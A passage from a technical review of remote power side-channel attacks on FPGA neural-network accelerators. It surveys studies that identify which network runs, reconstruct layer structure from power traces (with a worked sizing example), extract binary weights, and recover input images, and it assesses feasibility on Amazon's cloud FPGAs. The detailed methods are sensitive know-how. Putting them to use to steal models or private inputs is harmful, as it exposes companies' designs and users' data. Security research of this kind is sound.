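| Reading | Top-1, 1 second | Top-1, 3 seconds | Top-1, 5 seconds | Top-5, 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA current | 98.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| FPGA power | 92.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Memory current | 95.3% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| Processor current, full-power section | 82.3% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 98.2% |
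| Processor current, low-power section | 42.9% | 54.8% | 55.7% | 91.5% |
| FPGA voltage | 8.0% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 33.0% |
| Random guessing | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 12.8% |

Current works much better than voltage because the board's regulator holds the voltage nearly steady. In the team's test with circuits built to waste power, the current reading moved about 6,400 steps for each step of voltage. At that ratio, two networks drawing currents 100 milliamperes apart would differ by 100 current steps but only about a sixtieth of a voltage step. The voltage classifier still did better than guessing, perhaps because some networks made the reading switch between neighbouring values more often.

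The power reading follows the current closely but in coarser steps, each equivalent to about 29 milliamperes at 0.85 volts. The coarser steps may explain why power was 5 points behind current after one second but less than 1 point behind after three.

The poor result for voltage applies to this slow monitor, not to faster sensors built from the FPGA's own logic. In *MUXLeak*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues report stealing network architectures with over 90% accuracy using an on-chip voltage sensor made of multiplexers.

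One second of recording, which contains only about 28 new current readings, was enough for 98.0% accuracy. Most of the information is probably in the overall load. If the 39 networks' average currents were spread evenly over 1 ampere, neighbouring networks would be about 26 measurement steps apart, which is easy to detect once a few readings have been averaged to reduce noise. Extending the recording to three seconds cut the errors from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 330. Longer recordings brought no further improvement, so the remaining errors may come from networks that load the chip in nearly the same way.

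An outsider who could read only the memory's power monitor would still identify the network correctly about 96% of the time. This makes sense because the networks differ in how much data they move to and from memory. The processor's monitors were less useful, possibly because they also measure power used by the operating system and the spying program.

Zhang and colleagues do not say how many traces they recorded, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 99.7%. They also don't give the order of the recordings, which matters because a warm chip leaks more current. If all the traces of one network came from a warmer period than those of another, the classifier could partly learn the temperature, as happened with delay sensors when Glamočanin and colleagues recorded one class at a time. Cross-validation would not reveal the problem, since the training and test traces would share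 the same temperatures.

### Recognising the kind of circuit

Remote recognition of this kind began with workloads other than neural networks. In *Classifying Computations on Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, Gobulukoglu, Drewes and colleagues (2021) used a TDC to work out what else was running on an FPGA. The nine workloads were an otherwise empty chip, a bank of power-wasting circuits, a dedicated circuit for AES encryption, and two encryption programs, AES and PRESENT, each run separately on three small processors built from FPGA logic.

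The team recorded 250 traces of each workload and cut segments from them at random points. It turned each segment into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and trained an image-recognition network to identify the workload from the picture. With segments of about 16,000 readings, the classifier was right about 70% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 97.6% when the classifier only had to distinguish between the empty chip, the power wasters, the AES circuit and the small processors, with the processors treated as one class. Whole traces gave 91% accuracy on the nine workloads, but the team set this result aside because the workloads took different amounts of time and the classifier might have learned only how long each one lasts.

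Most of the errors were in identifying which program a small processor was running. On one of the processors, the classifier mistook AES for PRESENT about 49% of the time, which is little better than guessing. A DPU also runs different programs on one fixed circuit, but Zhang and colleagues had no such difficulty with it. Two encryption programs probably load a small processor in similar ways, while a large image network loads a DPU quite differently from a small one. If so, programs on a fixed circuit are hard to tell apart only when they create similar loads.

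The 70% may be too high, because the team split segments rather than whole recordings between the training and test sets. It had cut 45,000 segments from 2,250 recordings and chose 9,000 of them, an average of four per recording. Segments from the same recording could therefore end up in both sets, and the classifier could have recognised the recording instead of the workload. Keeping all of a recording's segments in the same set would have prevented this.

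*HAWC-Leak* (Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a neural network among its workloads, but its attacker has physical access to the board. The researchers measured the power supply of an FPGA on a CW305, a board made for such experiments, while it ran a cryptographic circuit (AES, elliptic-curve cryptography or SHA-256), ran a small convolutional network for 16 × 16-pixel images, or was idle. They collected about 10,000 traces for each of these five classes and reduced them to 21 features, such as the average, the sharpness of the peaks and the dominant frequencies. Because an AES encryption is very short, they used one random forest to search each trace for it with a sliding window. If it found none, a second random forest assigned the trace to one of the other four classes.

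The system made no errors on about 100 test traces per class. Even if the tests were independent, this result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 3% in any one class. The neural network also processed the same four image patterns in the test traces as in the training traces. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that a perfect score may mean the classifier has fitted the conditions of their laboratory.

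They also adjusted the recording settings to each workload. They took 130 readings for AES, 5,000 for the neural network, and 24,500, thinned out by a factor of 100, for each of the other three classes. Features such as total energy depend on the length of the recording, so the classifier may have partly recognised the settings rather than the workloads. A similar problem led Gobulukoglu and colleagues to discard their whole traces. An outsider who didn't know what was running could not have chosen the settings in advance. The experiment included only one neural network, so it could show that a network was running but not which one.

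In *A Practical Remote Power Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators in Cloud FPGAs*, Tian, Moini and colleagues recorded three accelerators separately on a rented Amazon cloud FPGA and compared the traces without training a classifier. For inputs of the same size, one accelerator took about 1.5 seconds between first receiving data and starting to compute, while another took about 10 milliseconds. That difference should be easy to recognise, but the slower accelerator's delay rose to as much as 20 seconds with other input sizes, so an outsider would need labelled examples for many sizes. The trace of the third accelerator, which only added vectors, was indistinguishable from noise.

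### Networks that are not on the list

These classifiers are all closed-set, so they always return one of the known networks, even if the trace came from a different one. Suppose the earlier three-network classifier receives a trace from a fourth network, D, with an average of 2,600 milliamperes and a standard deviation of 90. The distances are 1,200 to A, 703 to B and 652 to C. The classifier returns C, the nearest, although D draws 650 milliamperes more on average.

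High accuracy on a list of known networks can therefore be misleading. If half of the accelerators an outsider examined ran networks missing from the list, a classifier with 99.7% accuracy on the listed ones would name the right network less than half the time. Gobulukoglu and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues included an empty or idle chip as a class, but that class does not cover chips running unfamiliar networks.

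Open-set recognition first decides whether a trace matches any known example, and names the match only if there is one. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) explains that, with radio transmitters, a closed-set classifier would mistake an attacker's device for the legitimate device it most resembled and let it in. One remedy is to reject a signal when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold.

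With a maximum distance of 100 in the example, the classifier would reject D and still accept the trace from B. But it would also accept an unknown network whose trace was close to B's. A lower limit would accept fewer unknown networks, but it might also reject a trace from B recorded on a warm day.

A random forest's confidence may be a poor guide to whether a network is familiar, because its trees learn only to separate the known networks from one another. A test such as "is the average above 1,925 milliamperes?" separates C from B, but D also passes it. Most trees could therefore classify D as C, and the forest would appear confident even though D was not among the training examples. An outsider would probably need a separate measure of how far a trace lies from all the training examples.

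In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) used the unencrypted signals that schedule devices' transmissions over 5G to identify the type of network the devices were training together. Their system distinguishes three broad types of network and has to assign any other activity to a category called "Others". Its F1 score for recognising the type was 0.930. Identifying a type instead of an exact network could also help with power traces, because a network missing from the known examples might still resemble examples of the same type.

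Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers only on networks that were also in the training set. They could leave some of the 39 networks out of training and check whether the classifiers reject them, assign them to the right family or give them an unrelated name.

### Other boards, other work and other weights

Zhang and colleagues tested recognition only on the ZCU102. Chips can leak different amounts of current even on two boards of the same type. If network B drew 50 milliamperes more on another board, its average would match C's, and a classifier that relied on averages would confuse the two networks.

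The best evidence on this comes from Drewes and colleagues, who tested a classifier on a board it had not been trained on, although their test included no neural networks. When they trained and tested a classifier on the same board, it fitted quirks of that board's data and did not generalise to others. Training on more boards raised the typical accuracy. Subtracting a recording made with the target switched off narrowed the spread in accuracy between boards by a factor of 2.3. An outsider with a current monitor could similarly subtract the idle current, provided the accelerator was sometimes idle.

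Circuits that run at the same time are harder to recognise because a current monitor measures the combined current of everything on the FPGA's logic. Chowdhury and colleagues recorded what they call mixed traces from a chip that held both an AES circuit and an elliptic-curve circuit, but only one of them was computing at a time. If two of the 39 networks ran side by side, there would be 741 possible pairs, and an outsider would have to record examples of every pair or find a way to separate the two networks' contributions to the current.

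Zhang and colleagues tested networks that were busy all the time, but a network may sometimes be idle even when it runs alone. Suppose a network draws 2 amperes while working and 1 ampere while idle. If it works 30% of the time, it averages 1.3 amperes, the same as a lighter network that draws 1.3 amperes continuously. Long pauses would show up in the trace, but pauses much shorter than the 35 milliseconds between readings might not. An outsider who can send queries avoids this problem by keeping the accelerator busy.

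The 39 networks also had different structures, so the experiment cannot show whether the classifier would recognise the same structure with different weights. A company that retrains ResNet-50 on its own photographs changes both the weights and the inputs, and therefore how many bits switch. If these changes barely affect the current, an outsider could still recognise a ResNet-50 but could not tell whose it is. If they affect the current a lot, the outsider might mistake the network for another architecture. Training the classifier on several versions of each network and testing it on other versions would show which is the case.

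Two versions of one network are likely to be much harder to tell apart than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Meyers needed challenges calculated from the weights, and an outsider does not have the weights.

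## How much can be learned about a network that is not among the known examples?

An outsider can often recover much of an unknown network's structure: the order of its layers, their types and, less reliably, their sizes. The network as a whole can be new, but each layer has to resemble layers the outsider has already recorded. Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues trained their classifiers on variants of AlexNet, an image network, and recovered 94.5% of the structure of VGG16, which arranges its layers differently. But researchers have tested these attacks only on the type of accelerator they trained them on. A network's weights are also much harder to recover remotely than its structure.

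### From trace to structure

Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues divide a trace into layers, identify each layer's type, estimate its size and combine the results. Suppose an outsider does this with a small image network on a shared-engine accelerator that runs one layer at a time and performs 16 multiplications per clock cycle. The outsider knows that the service sorts greyscale images of 16 × 16 pixels into 32 classes. The sensor takes one reading per cycle.

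Before each layer, the engine waits briefly while the processor sends the layer's settings and weights. It draws little power during this wait, so the trace has a gap between layers. A single reading can be misleading, though. If a busy layer lowers the sensor's reading by 20, 21, 3, 19 and 20 steps in successive cycles, the 3 looks like a gap. So the outsider classifies each reading as "layer" or "gap" and takes a majority vote over a sliding window. In a window of these five readings, "layer" wins by four to one. If the window is more than twice as long as a gap, the gap loses the vote and the layers on either side merge into one.

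Suppose the trace divides into four phases:

| Phase | Readings | Average drop | Operations (readings × 16) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,152 | 20 | 18,432 | Convolutional |
| 2 | 128 | 6 | 2,048 | Pooling |
| 3 | 2,048 | 15 | 32,768 | Fully connected |
| 4 | 128 | 15 | 2,048 | Fully connected |

Phases 2 and 4 are equally long, but phase 2 draws much less power because it is a pooling layer, which only compares numbers. A classifier trained on labelled layers of each type can use this and many other differences to fill in the last column.

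The sizes follow from how many multiplications each type of layer needs:

$$\text{fully connected: } N_{i-1} \times N_i \qquad\qquad \text{convolutional: } W_i^2 \times F^2 \times D_{i-1} \times D_i$$

For layer *i*, *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of neurons, *W<sub>i</sub>* is the output width in pixels, *F* is the kernel width, and *D<sub>i</sub>* is the number of filters, each of which produces one output channel.

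If the output of phase 1 is as wide as the input, then 18,432 = 16² × *F*² × 1 × *D*, so *F*² × *D* = 72. Eight 3 × 3 filters, eighteen 2 × 2 filters and two 6 × 6 filters would all fit. If the pooling layer in phase 2 divides each channel into non-overlapping squares, it handles each value once, which takes 16² × *D* operations. The outsider counted 2,048, so there are eight channels and the filters are 3 × 3.

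The outsider can work out the rest backward from the last layer, which has 32 neurons, one for each class. The layer before it therefore has 2,048 ÷ 32 = 64 neurons. That layer must receive 32,768 ÷ 64 = 512 inputs, which is 8 × 8 values in each of eight channels, so the pooling layer halved the width from 16 to 8, using 2 × 2 squares. The recovered structure is a convolutional layer with eight 3 × 3 filters, 2 × 2 pooling, and fully connected layers of 64 and 32 neurons.

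Real traces are less exact because an engine may wait for memory or leave some multipliers idle. Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to recognise common settings, then corrected some of the classifiers' errors using rules about which settings can occur together.

### Two attacks from 2021

Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues tested their attack on a ZedBoard, a small FPGA board, running an accelerator that computes one layer at a time. Their sensor added up the counts of 20 ring oscillators and took more than 20,000 readings per inference. They trained the classifiers on 30 variants of AlexNet with different layers and settings.

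The classifier distinguished layers from gaps with 62% accuracy using single readings, and with 97% accuracy using a vote over windows of 300 readings. Accuracy fell to 87% when the team confined all the oscillators to one part of the chip, as a cloud provider might, and to 89% when another circuit was multiplying matrices at the same time.

The best classifiers identified layer types with 100% accuracy, using 28 features of each phase. Every classifier scored below 40% when given the raw readings instead. The best accuracy for each size or similar setting was between 94% and 97%.

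The team then recovered three complete networks. The score counts each layer's type as one element and each of its settings as another. The recovered version of a network with five fully connected layers had no errors. For AlexNet, three of 35 elements were wrong, giving a score of 91.4%. The recovered version had 128 filters instead of 96 in one layer, a 3 × 3 kernel instead of 5 × 5 in another, and a stride (the distance the kernel moves at each step) of 2 instead of 1 in a third. For VGG16, four of 73 elements were wrong after correction.

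These scores probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The paper describes them as averages over 20 traces, but they exactly match the errors in the best sequence recovered for each network, so a typical trace may give a worse result. VGG16 is also easy to guess, because all 13 of its convolutional layers use 3 × 3 kernels and a stride of 1. An outsider who assumed these common settings would get 26 of the 73 elements right without the power readings.

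In the same year, Tian, Moini and colleagues attacked the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), a shared-engine accelerator that others had designed, in *Remote Power Attacks on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*. The VTA has instructions for loading data, multiplying matrices, doing simpler arithmetic and storing results, and it can run several at once. Its compiler splits each layer into one or more groups of instructions. The 16 layers of ResNet-18 that ran on the VTA became 307 groups, so counting bursts of activity would not reveal the number of layers.

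Tian and colleagues placed a TDC beside the VTA on a ZC706 board and looked at how the size of a matrix multiplication changed the trace. More input channels produced more peaks, more output channels moved the peaks further apart, and processing more images at once made the voltage drops deeper. The input values made little difference, so an outsider could average runs on different images. This helps because each published trace is an average of 50 runs. At 50 runs per group, recording all of ResNet-18 would take 15,350 inferences.

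The researchers read approximate sizes from the graphs and showed that the traces of ResNet-18 and MobileNet differed clearly, so the VTA does leak information about structure. They did not reconstruct a complete unknown network, and they gave no overall accuracy, so it is unclear how often an attacker would interpret that information correctly.

### Translating the whole trace

When an attack begins by dividing the trace, a mistake in the division carries over into every later step. Yan and colleagues avoided this in their MERCURY attack on Nvidia's NVDLA accelerator by treating the task like translation, with the power trace as the input sentence and the list of layers as the output.

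The more accurate translator was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence while keeping track of what came before. It gives each short piece of the trace either a layer label or a blank. For the four-layer example, it might produce C C – P – F F – F, where C, P and F stand for the three types of layer and the dashes are blanks. Merging repeated labels and then deleting the blanks leaves C, P, F, F. The blank between the two groups of F prevents them from being merged into one layer.

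The team ran 160 randomly generated networks of 2 to 16 layers on a ZC706 board and recorded their power draw with a TDC. The attack needed a trace from only one inference, which contained more than 300,000 readings. To score a result, the researchers counted how many layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct it, then divided by the true number of layers. Reading C, P, F, F as C, F, F would count as a 25% error, because one of the four layers is missing.

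The error on test traces was 2% when the networks processed handwritten digits and 16% when they processed small colour photographs. The paper's headline error rate of below 1% is lower than any of its test results. Even the 2% may be a poor guide to the error on unfamiliar networks. The team appears to have recorded about 2,700 training traces and 200 test traces from each network, so the translator could have done well partly by recognising networks from its training data.

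MERCURY also recovers only part of a network's structure. It has labels for 12 kinds of convolutional layer, which differ in kernel width and number of output channels, but only one label for all fully connected layers, so it cannot distinguish a fully connected layer of 100 neurons from one of 500.

In this test, moving the sensor raised the error from 14% in its original position to between 25% and 51% in five others. After the team added some training traces from those positions, the error there fell to between 15% and 23%.

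Yan and colleagues also found that the parts of a trace that most influenced a second translator were mostly near the beginning. They suspect that much of the information leaks while the processor sends the layers' settings to the accelerator. If so, MERCURY has partly learned how NVDLA loads a network, which might not help it with an accelerator that loads networks differently.

Zhang, Zou and colleagues used a similar translator with MUXLeak, their multiplexer sensor. On a PYNQ-Z2 board, they recorded 40 traces from each of 120 networks with 4 to 16 layers, some from the AlexNet and VGG families and others random. The recovered sequences were 91.1% similar to the true ones, but they listed only layer types. An AlexNet sequence with one extra convolutional layer was among the worse results. Errors were more common in the second half of a network, where the team believes the layers handle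 less data and finish sooner.

This may be better evidence about unfamiliar networks than MERCURY's lower error rate. The team reports testing 12 networks with 40 traces each, which is a tenth of the networks and all of their traces. That split suggests that none of the 12 were used to train the translator. But the description isn't explicit, and the paper also calls the 12 networks "profiled models".

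### What if the neurons share hardware?

The outsider in the four-layer example knew that the engine performed 16 operations per cycle. If it performed 64, each phase would contain four times as many operations. The phase lengths would then fit a network with 32 filters, 4 × 4 pooling and 256 neurons in its third layer.

Folding creates the same ambiguity in each layer of a FINN accelerator, because 16 hardware units may serve 16 neurons or 64. In a 2022 study with Dennis Gnad and Mehdi Tahoori, Meyers tested what happens when an attacker assumes that every neuron has its own hardware.

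The study used four fully connected networks for handwritten digits and one convolutional network for colour photographs. The fully connected networks had 16, 20, 32 or 64 neurons in each of three hidden layers (the layers before the output layer), and their weights were −1, 0 or +1. The team paired the five networks with different foldings to make 26 combinations. It trained random forests on traces from one Pynq-Z1 board and tested them on traces from another.

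The team first trained a classifier to count neurons using only unfolded layers of 16, 20 or 32 neurons. In cross-validation on unfolded layers, it was always correct. On folded layers, its accuracy was 48% on the first board and 44% on the second, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three sizes. A classifier trained on layers with various foldings reached 79% on the second board.

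The researchers then used one classifier to identify the folding and a separate classifier for that folding to count the neurons. For layers folded by four, this raised the accuracy on the second board to 100%. The folding must divide the number of neurons evenly, so knowing it can rule out some sizes. Folding by five, for example, would leave only 20. But folding by four leaves all four sizes possible, so the second classifier still had to distinguish between them.

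Meyers summarises the improvement as a rise from 44% to 100%, but only the last 21 points came from identifying the folding first. Including folded layers in the training examples had already raised the figure from 44% to 79%.

The folding classifier also worked on some networks with layer sizes it had not seen. Its fully connected training examples had 20 or 64 neurons per layer, yet it identified the folding of the 32-neuron network with at least 99% accuracy and that of the 16-neuron network with 98%. A classifier trained only on fully connected networks scored 36% on the convolutional one, and adding convolutional examples to its training raised this to 100% on the second board. A folding classifier may therefore fail on a kind of layer missing from its training examples, even when the same framework generated both accelerators.

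Temperature had a smaller effect. The team trained the classifier at room temperature and tested it with the second board at 0, 40 and 70°C. The lowest accuracy was 93%, for the 20-neuron network.

A real attacker would have less help than the attacker in the experiment, who had the extra wires that marked the layer boundaries, knew when each inference started, and had already recorded networks with the same number of layers. The folding classifier worked on new sizes, but the classifiers that counted neurons could only output sizes from their training examples.

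In 2025, Lomet and colleagues made some of the conditions harder. They recorded a FINN accelerator in the middle of processing a batch of images, so the traces did not include the visible start of an inference. Linux was also running on the processor beside the FPGA, which added noise. They built eight versions of a five-layer network that reads digits, using four degrees of parallelism and either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers.

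A pattern in the traces repeated more often as more hardware worked in parallel. A random forest identified the parallelism and the number format with an average accuracy of 96.7% from one trace and 99.96% from four traces averaged together. Each trace contained about 129,000 readings, which the team compressed to 40 numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the traces differ most. Analysing one trace took 0.4 seconds, compared with almost two minutes for the kind of features Meyers used.

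This attack cannot yet be the first step against an unknown network, because all eight versions ran the same network, which the attacker was assumed to know. An attacker who needs the folding to work out a network's structure would first need that structure to train the classifier. Testing the classifier on networks missing from its training examples, as Meyers did, would show whether it can identify the folding of a network whose structure the attacker does not know.

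### Structure without weights

A recovered structure cannot classify anything until someone trains it. Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues trained both the original AlexNet and their recovered version on small photographs in 200 classes. The top answer was right 31% of the time for the original and 24% for the recovered version. The right class was among the top five answers 57% of the time for the original and 55% for the recovered version. The recovered structure would therefore save a competitor some design work, but not the cost of the data and the training.

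Even the small four-layer example has 34,888 weights (72 + 32,768 + 2,048), not counting biases. Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues also tried to infer the weights of a tiny binary network with layers of three, two and two neurons, using random inputs, but their accuracy was below 50%.

In 2022, Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues remotely recovered weights from a binary network on an FPGA (*High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*). Their accelerator processed one input value per clock cycle, adding it to a running total if the weight was +1 and subtracting it if the weight was −1. The attacker works on three weights at a time, which have only eight possible combinations. For each combination, the attacker predicts how many bits of the running total should change for many known inputs. The attacker then picks the combination whose predictions best match the sensor readings,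 and can repeat this for the next three weights.

A TDC needed 25,000 traces, whereas an oscilloscope needed 400. Even this result depended on several favourable conditions:

- The attacker knew every input and the network's structure.
- The sensor started recording at the same moment as the calculation.
- The board was a low-noise model.
- The design contained 256 copies of the multiply-and-add unit, because the signal from one was too weak.

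Dubey and colleagues show results for only the first three weights. They expect the attack to work with fewer copies if the attacker records more traces. But when an accelerator computes many different neurons at once, the signal from each weight is mixed with the signals from many others. Meyers considers weight extraction especially difficult on such highly parallel accelerators.

### Would these attacks work on an unfamiliar accelerator?

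The attacks differ in whether they tested new networks, but none tested a new type of accelerator:

| Study | Target and sensor | What it recovered | Best test result | Were the test networks new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues | Accelerator that runs one layer at a time, ring oscillators | Layer types and settings | 91% to 100% of elements | Yes, but with familiar layer settings |
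| Tian and colleagues | VTA, TDC | Approximate matrix sizes | No overall figure | No |
| Yan and colleagues | NVDLA, TDC | Layer types and some convolutional settings | 2% error on digits, 16% on photographs | Apparently not |
| Zhang, Zou and colleagues | Accelerator on a PYNQ-Z2, multiplexer sensor | Layer types | 91.1% similarity | Apparently yes |
| Meyers | FINN, TDC | Folding and neurons per layer | 98% to 100% for folding, 100% for neurons when folded by four | Partly, for folding |
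| Lomet and colleagues | FINN, TDC | Parallelism and number format | 96.7% from one trace | No |

Dividing the power trace into layers might work on an unfamiliar accelerator if it also pauses between layers. The methods for identifying layer types and sizes are less likely to carry over. A classifier trained on the VTA would associate large matrices with many small peaks, while on NVDLA a large layer appears as a series of batches. A dataflow accelerator may not show separate layers at all. These closed-set classifiers would still return a structure, which could look plausible but be wrong.

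If the accelerator is public, though, an outsider can record new training traces on another board. Keeping the design secret may only delay this. Lomet and colleagues cite an attack that used electromagnetic emissions to work out the structure and scheduling of AMD's encrypted DPU. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* proposes that attackers could reverse-engineer an unknown accelerator before trying to steal its data. To imitate a private design well enough for training, an outsider would probably also need details such as its folding.

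New kinds of network are a separate obstacle. ResNet, for example, has connections that skip some layers, and a simple list of layers cannot show where these connections begin and end. Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues left such connections for future work, and the label sequences in the two translation attacks cannot represent them. None of these studies attacked a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Mohammadi and colleagues list possible threats to transformers as a topic for future research.

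## What does this mean for FPGA accelerators in use today?

Most attacks in the laboratory studies need a sensor on the victim's chip, and few outsiders can put one there today. Amazon rents each cloud FPGA to one customer at a time, so an attacker cannot load a sensor circuit beside someone else's accelerator. Boards that combine a processor with an FPGA are easier targets, because an ordinary program can sometimes read the board's electrical current sensors.

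### Rented FPGAs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has offered two generations of FPGA machines, F1 and F2. When it introduced F1, AWS described the FPGAs as "dedicated to the instance", the virtual machine that a customer rents. It later set F1's retirement for December 20, 2025. F2 went on sale in December 2024, and AWS announced its extension to Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada in *Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available* (2025).

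The smallest F2 machine has one whole FPGA and the largest has eight, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances*. AWS's developer guide describes two parts on each FPGA, with no third part for another customer. Amazon's own logic, called the shell, manages the chip and its connections, and the customer's design can use the remaining 88% of the resources. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, from October 2026, also describes F1 and F2 as single-tenant and sets its own attack in "an anticipated multi-tenant future".

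Customers may still share a server. The largest F2 machine has eight times as many FPGAs and virtual processors as the smallest, so Amazon could fit eight small customers into the same hardware. Jeff Barr of the AWS blog lists dedicated hosts, which reserve a whole server for one customer, among the purchasing options. In 2018, Schellenberg and colleagues showed that a sensor in one chip can pick up the power draw of another chip on the same board. None of the cloud experiments described here tried this between FPGAs rented by different customers.

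A customer could also load a spy's sensor without knowing it. Engineers often use ready-made circuit blocks, and one of these could contain a hidden sensor, although the sensor would also need a way to send its readings out. Moini and colleagues point out that their attack would work on an unshared FPGA if the accelerator sat next to a block from an untrusted supplier. The trained network can also be a risk, since Meyers trained networks whose power draw revealed their answers more clearly, without changing the hardware. A spy would still need a sensor to measure that power draw.

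Amazon gives F1 customers a command that reports the power draw of their own FPGA, but Tian and colleagues found it too coarse for their purposes because the reading updates only every few seconds. *AmpereBleed* uses current monitors that update roughly a hundred times as often.

### Boards with readable current monitors

*AmpereBleed* needed only a program on the board's processor and permission to read the monitors. A factory camera could meet both conditions if it ran a defect-spotting network on its FPGA and let customers install their own apps on its processor. An app could then record the current and compare it with examples from known networks. If the camera ran only its maker's software, an outsider would first have to break in. An intruder with administrator rights could probably copy the network's files, which would be much more useful than a power trace.

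The ZCU102 in that experiment is a development board. Manufacturers may leave the monitors out of finished products to save money, or use a version of Linux that hides the readings. It is therefore unclear how many products in use are vulnerable.

| Deployment | Who might measure it | What they would need | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon F2 | Another customer | A sensor on the same FPGA | No |
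| FPGA with circuit blocks from other suppliers | A supplier | A hidden sensor and a way to send out its readings | Yes |
| Board with a processor and an FPGA | Anyone whose program runs on the processor | Readable current monitors | Yes, on some boards |
| Device sold to the public | Its buyer | A probe and access to the circuit board | Yes |
| FPGA shared by several customers | Another customer | A sensor in their own part of the chip | Only where someone operates such a system |

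### Experiments on Amazon's FPGAs

Researchers have tested these attacks on Amazon's FPGAs by loading both the victim's accelerator and the attacker's sensor onto the same chip themselves. They could do this because one customer controls the whole chip.

In 2020, Glamočanin, Coulon and colleagues recovered the secret key from an AES encryption circuit on F1 (*Are Cloud FPGAs Really Vulnerable to Power Analysis Attacks?*). Most earlier attacks had used laboratory boards, so it was unclear whether they would work on a real cloud machine. The team had to adapt its delay sensor to Amazon's chip, where the delay does not increase steadily from one output of the carry chain to the next. The experiment showed that cloud FPGAs leak information through their supply voltage, but it did not involve a neural network. An attacker targeting AES can also combine traces from many encryptions that use the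 same key, whereas a neural network may process a different image every time.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested a setup closer to that of a real accelerator. They used AMD's Vitis software, which packages each circuit as a module with standard connections and links the modules to Amazon's shell. They packaged a TDC the same way and ran it beside each of their three accelerators at 125 megahertz.

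A long recording would have filled the sensor's memory, mostly with noise. Tian and colleagues therefore measured the average reading while the accelerator was idle, then stored only the readings below it, along with their times. This kept the voltage drops and let the team place them correctly in time.

The sensor also had to know when to start without a wire from the victim's circuit. Tian and colleagues made it wait for two large drops:

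1. The first drop occurs when data begin moving between Amazon's shell and the customer's circuits.
2. The second occurs when the accelerator begins computing, and the sensor then records a detailed trace.

The result looked very similar to a trace recorded with a wire, and Tian and colleagues concluded that it had enough information to reveal the sizes of the matrices being multiplied. They gave no accuracy figure. The attacker has to try different trigger levels until one works. On a shared chip, a third customer's data transfer could cause a similar drop and start the recording at the wrong moment.

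Controlling both circuits also made these experiments easier because the researchers did not have to find the victim among thousands of machines, could run the accelerator as often as they liked, and had the rest of the chip to themselves. According to *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, none of the closely related studies on recovering inputs included additional tenants, although Moini and colleagues deliberately put extra load on the power delivery network.

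Cloud hardware seems to be a harder target than a laboratory board. Tian and colleagues describe F1's power supply as more stable, and Moini and colleagues got slightly worse results on F1 than on their local boards. These tests all used F1, which had a different chip from F2, but both chips belong to the same AMD family, so F2 probably leaks in a similar way. Someone would still have to measure how much it leaks.

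### What can a spy do after identifying a network?

A network structure that a company designed itself may be a valuable secret, but the name of a published network such as ResNet-50 is not much of one.

Identifying the network can also help a spy prepare a more serious attack. A spy who knows which network and accelerator a victim uses can profile them on another board to learn how the power draw depends on the input. If the victim is a hospital service that examines scans, the spy might then find out what the scans show. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* assumes that the attacker already knows the network's structure and much of the circuit's design, including how many calculations run in parallel and in what order.

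Knowing the structure could also help someone sabotage a network. The same study cites an attack by Luo and colleagues that lowered a network's accuracy by causing faults at precise moments. An attacker who knew the order of the layers could choose those moments better. However, faults are not always easy to cause. Moini and colleagues cite an experiment on an Intel FPGA in which Boutros and colleagues deliberately drew excessive power, but the network's answers stayed correct. The circuit had enough spare time in each clock cycle to tolerate the resulting slowdown, and the network could tolerate some errors.

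### Recovering the input image

In 2018, Wei and colleagues recovered images of handwritten digits from an FPGA by connecting an oscilloscope to its power supply. Moini and colleagues did the same remotely in 2021 with a TDC. They attacked a binary network whose first layer slides a 3 × 3 window over a 28 × 28 pixel image. The circuit takes in one new pixel per clock cycle, so each reading's position in the trace corresponds to a position in the image.

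The background pixels of a digit image are black and have the value 0, so few bits change while the window passes over them. When the window reaches a pen stroke, more bits change and the voltage drops further. For example, a row of pixels might cause drops of 1, 1, 4, 5, 4 and 1 steps. If the attacker counts every drop above 2.5 as part of the digit, the row becomes two background pixels, three digit pixels and one background pixel. Repeating this for every row gives a black-and-white picture.

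Moini and colleagues reduced noise by averaging many traces of the same image and filtering out slow voltage changes. They then used a histogram of the readings to choose the boundary between digit and background, and cleaned up the picture with another filter. They did not need the network's weights, but they did have to know when the first layer was running and how the circuit moved through the image. An attacker might get this kind of information by identifying the accelerator first.

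The team compared each recovered picture with the original using normalised cross-correlation, which is 100% for identical patterns. The best result was 79% on local boards and 72% on F1. Typical pictures were less accurate, but the team reports that all the digits it tested were clearly recognisable. Digits are easy to recover because they have only a bright stroke on a dark background. The victim's circuit also ran at only 1 to 5 megahertz, far slower than a normal accelerator.

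In *Power2Picture* (2023), Huegle, Meyers and others trained a generative network to turn traces into images of digits and clothes. Meyers and two colleagues later extended the idea to sound. According to Meyers, these attacks also work on different boards and under varying operating conditions. But a generative network learns what its training pictures look like, so it can produce a convincing digit even when the trace contains little information. An attacker needs to know which details came from the victim's image rather than from the network.

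### How much of a recovered photograph is real?

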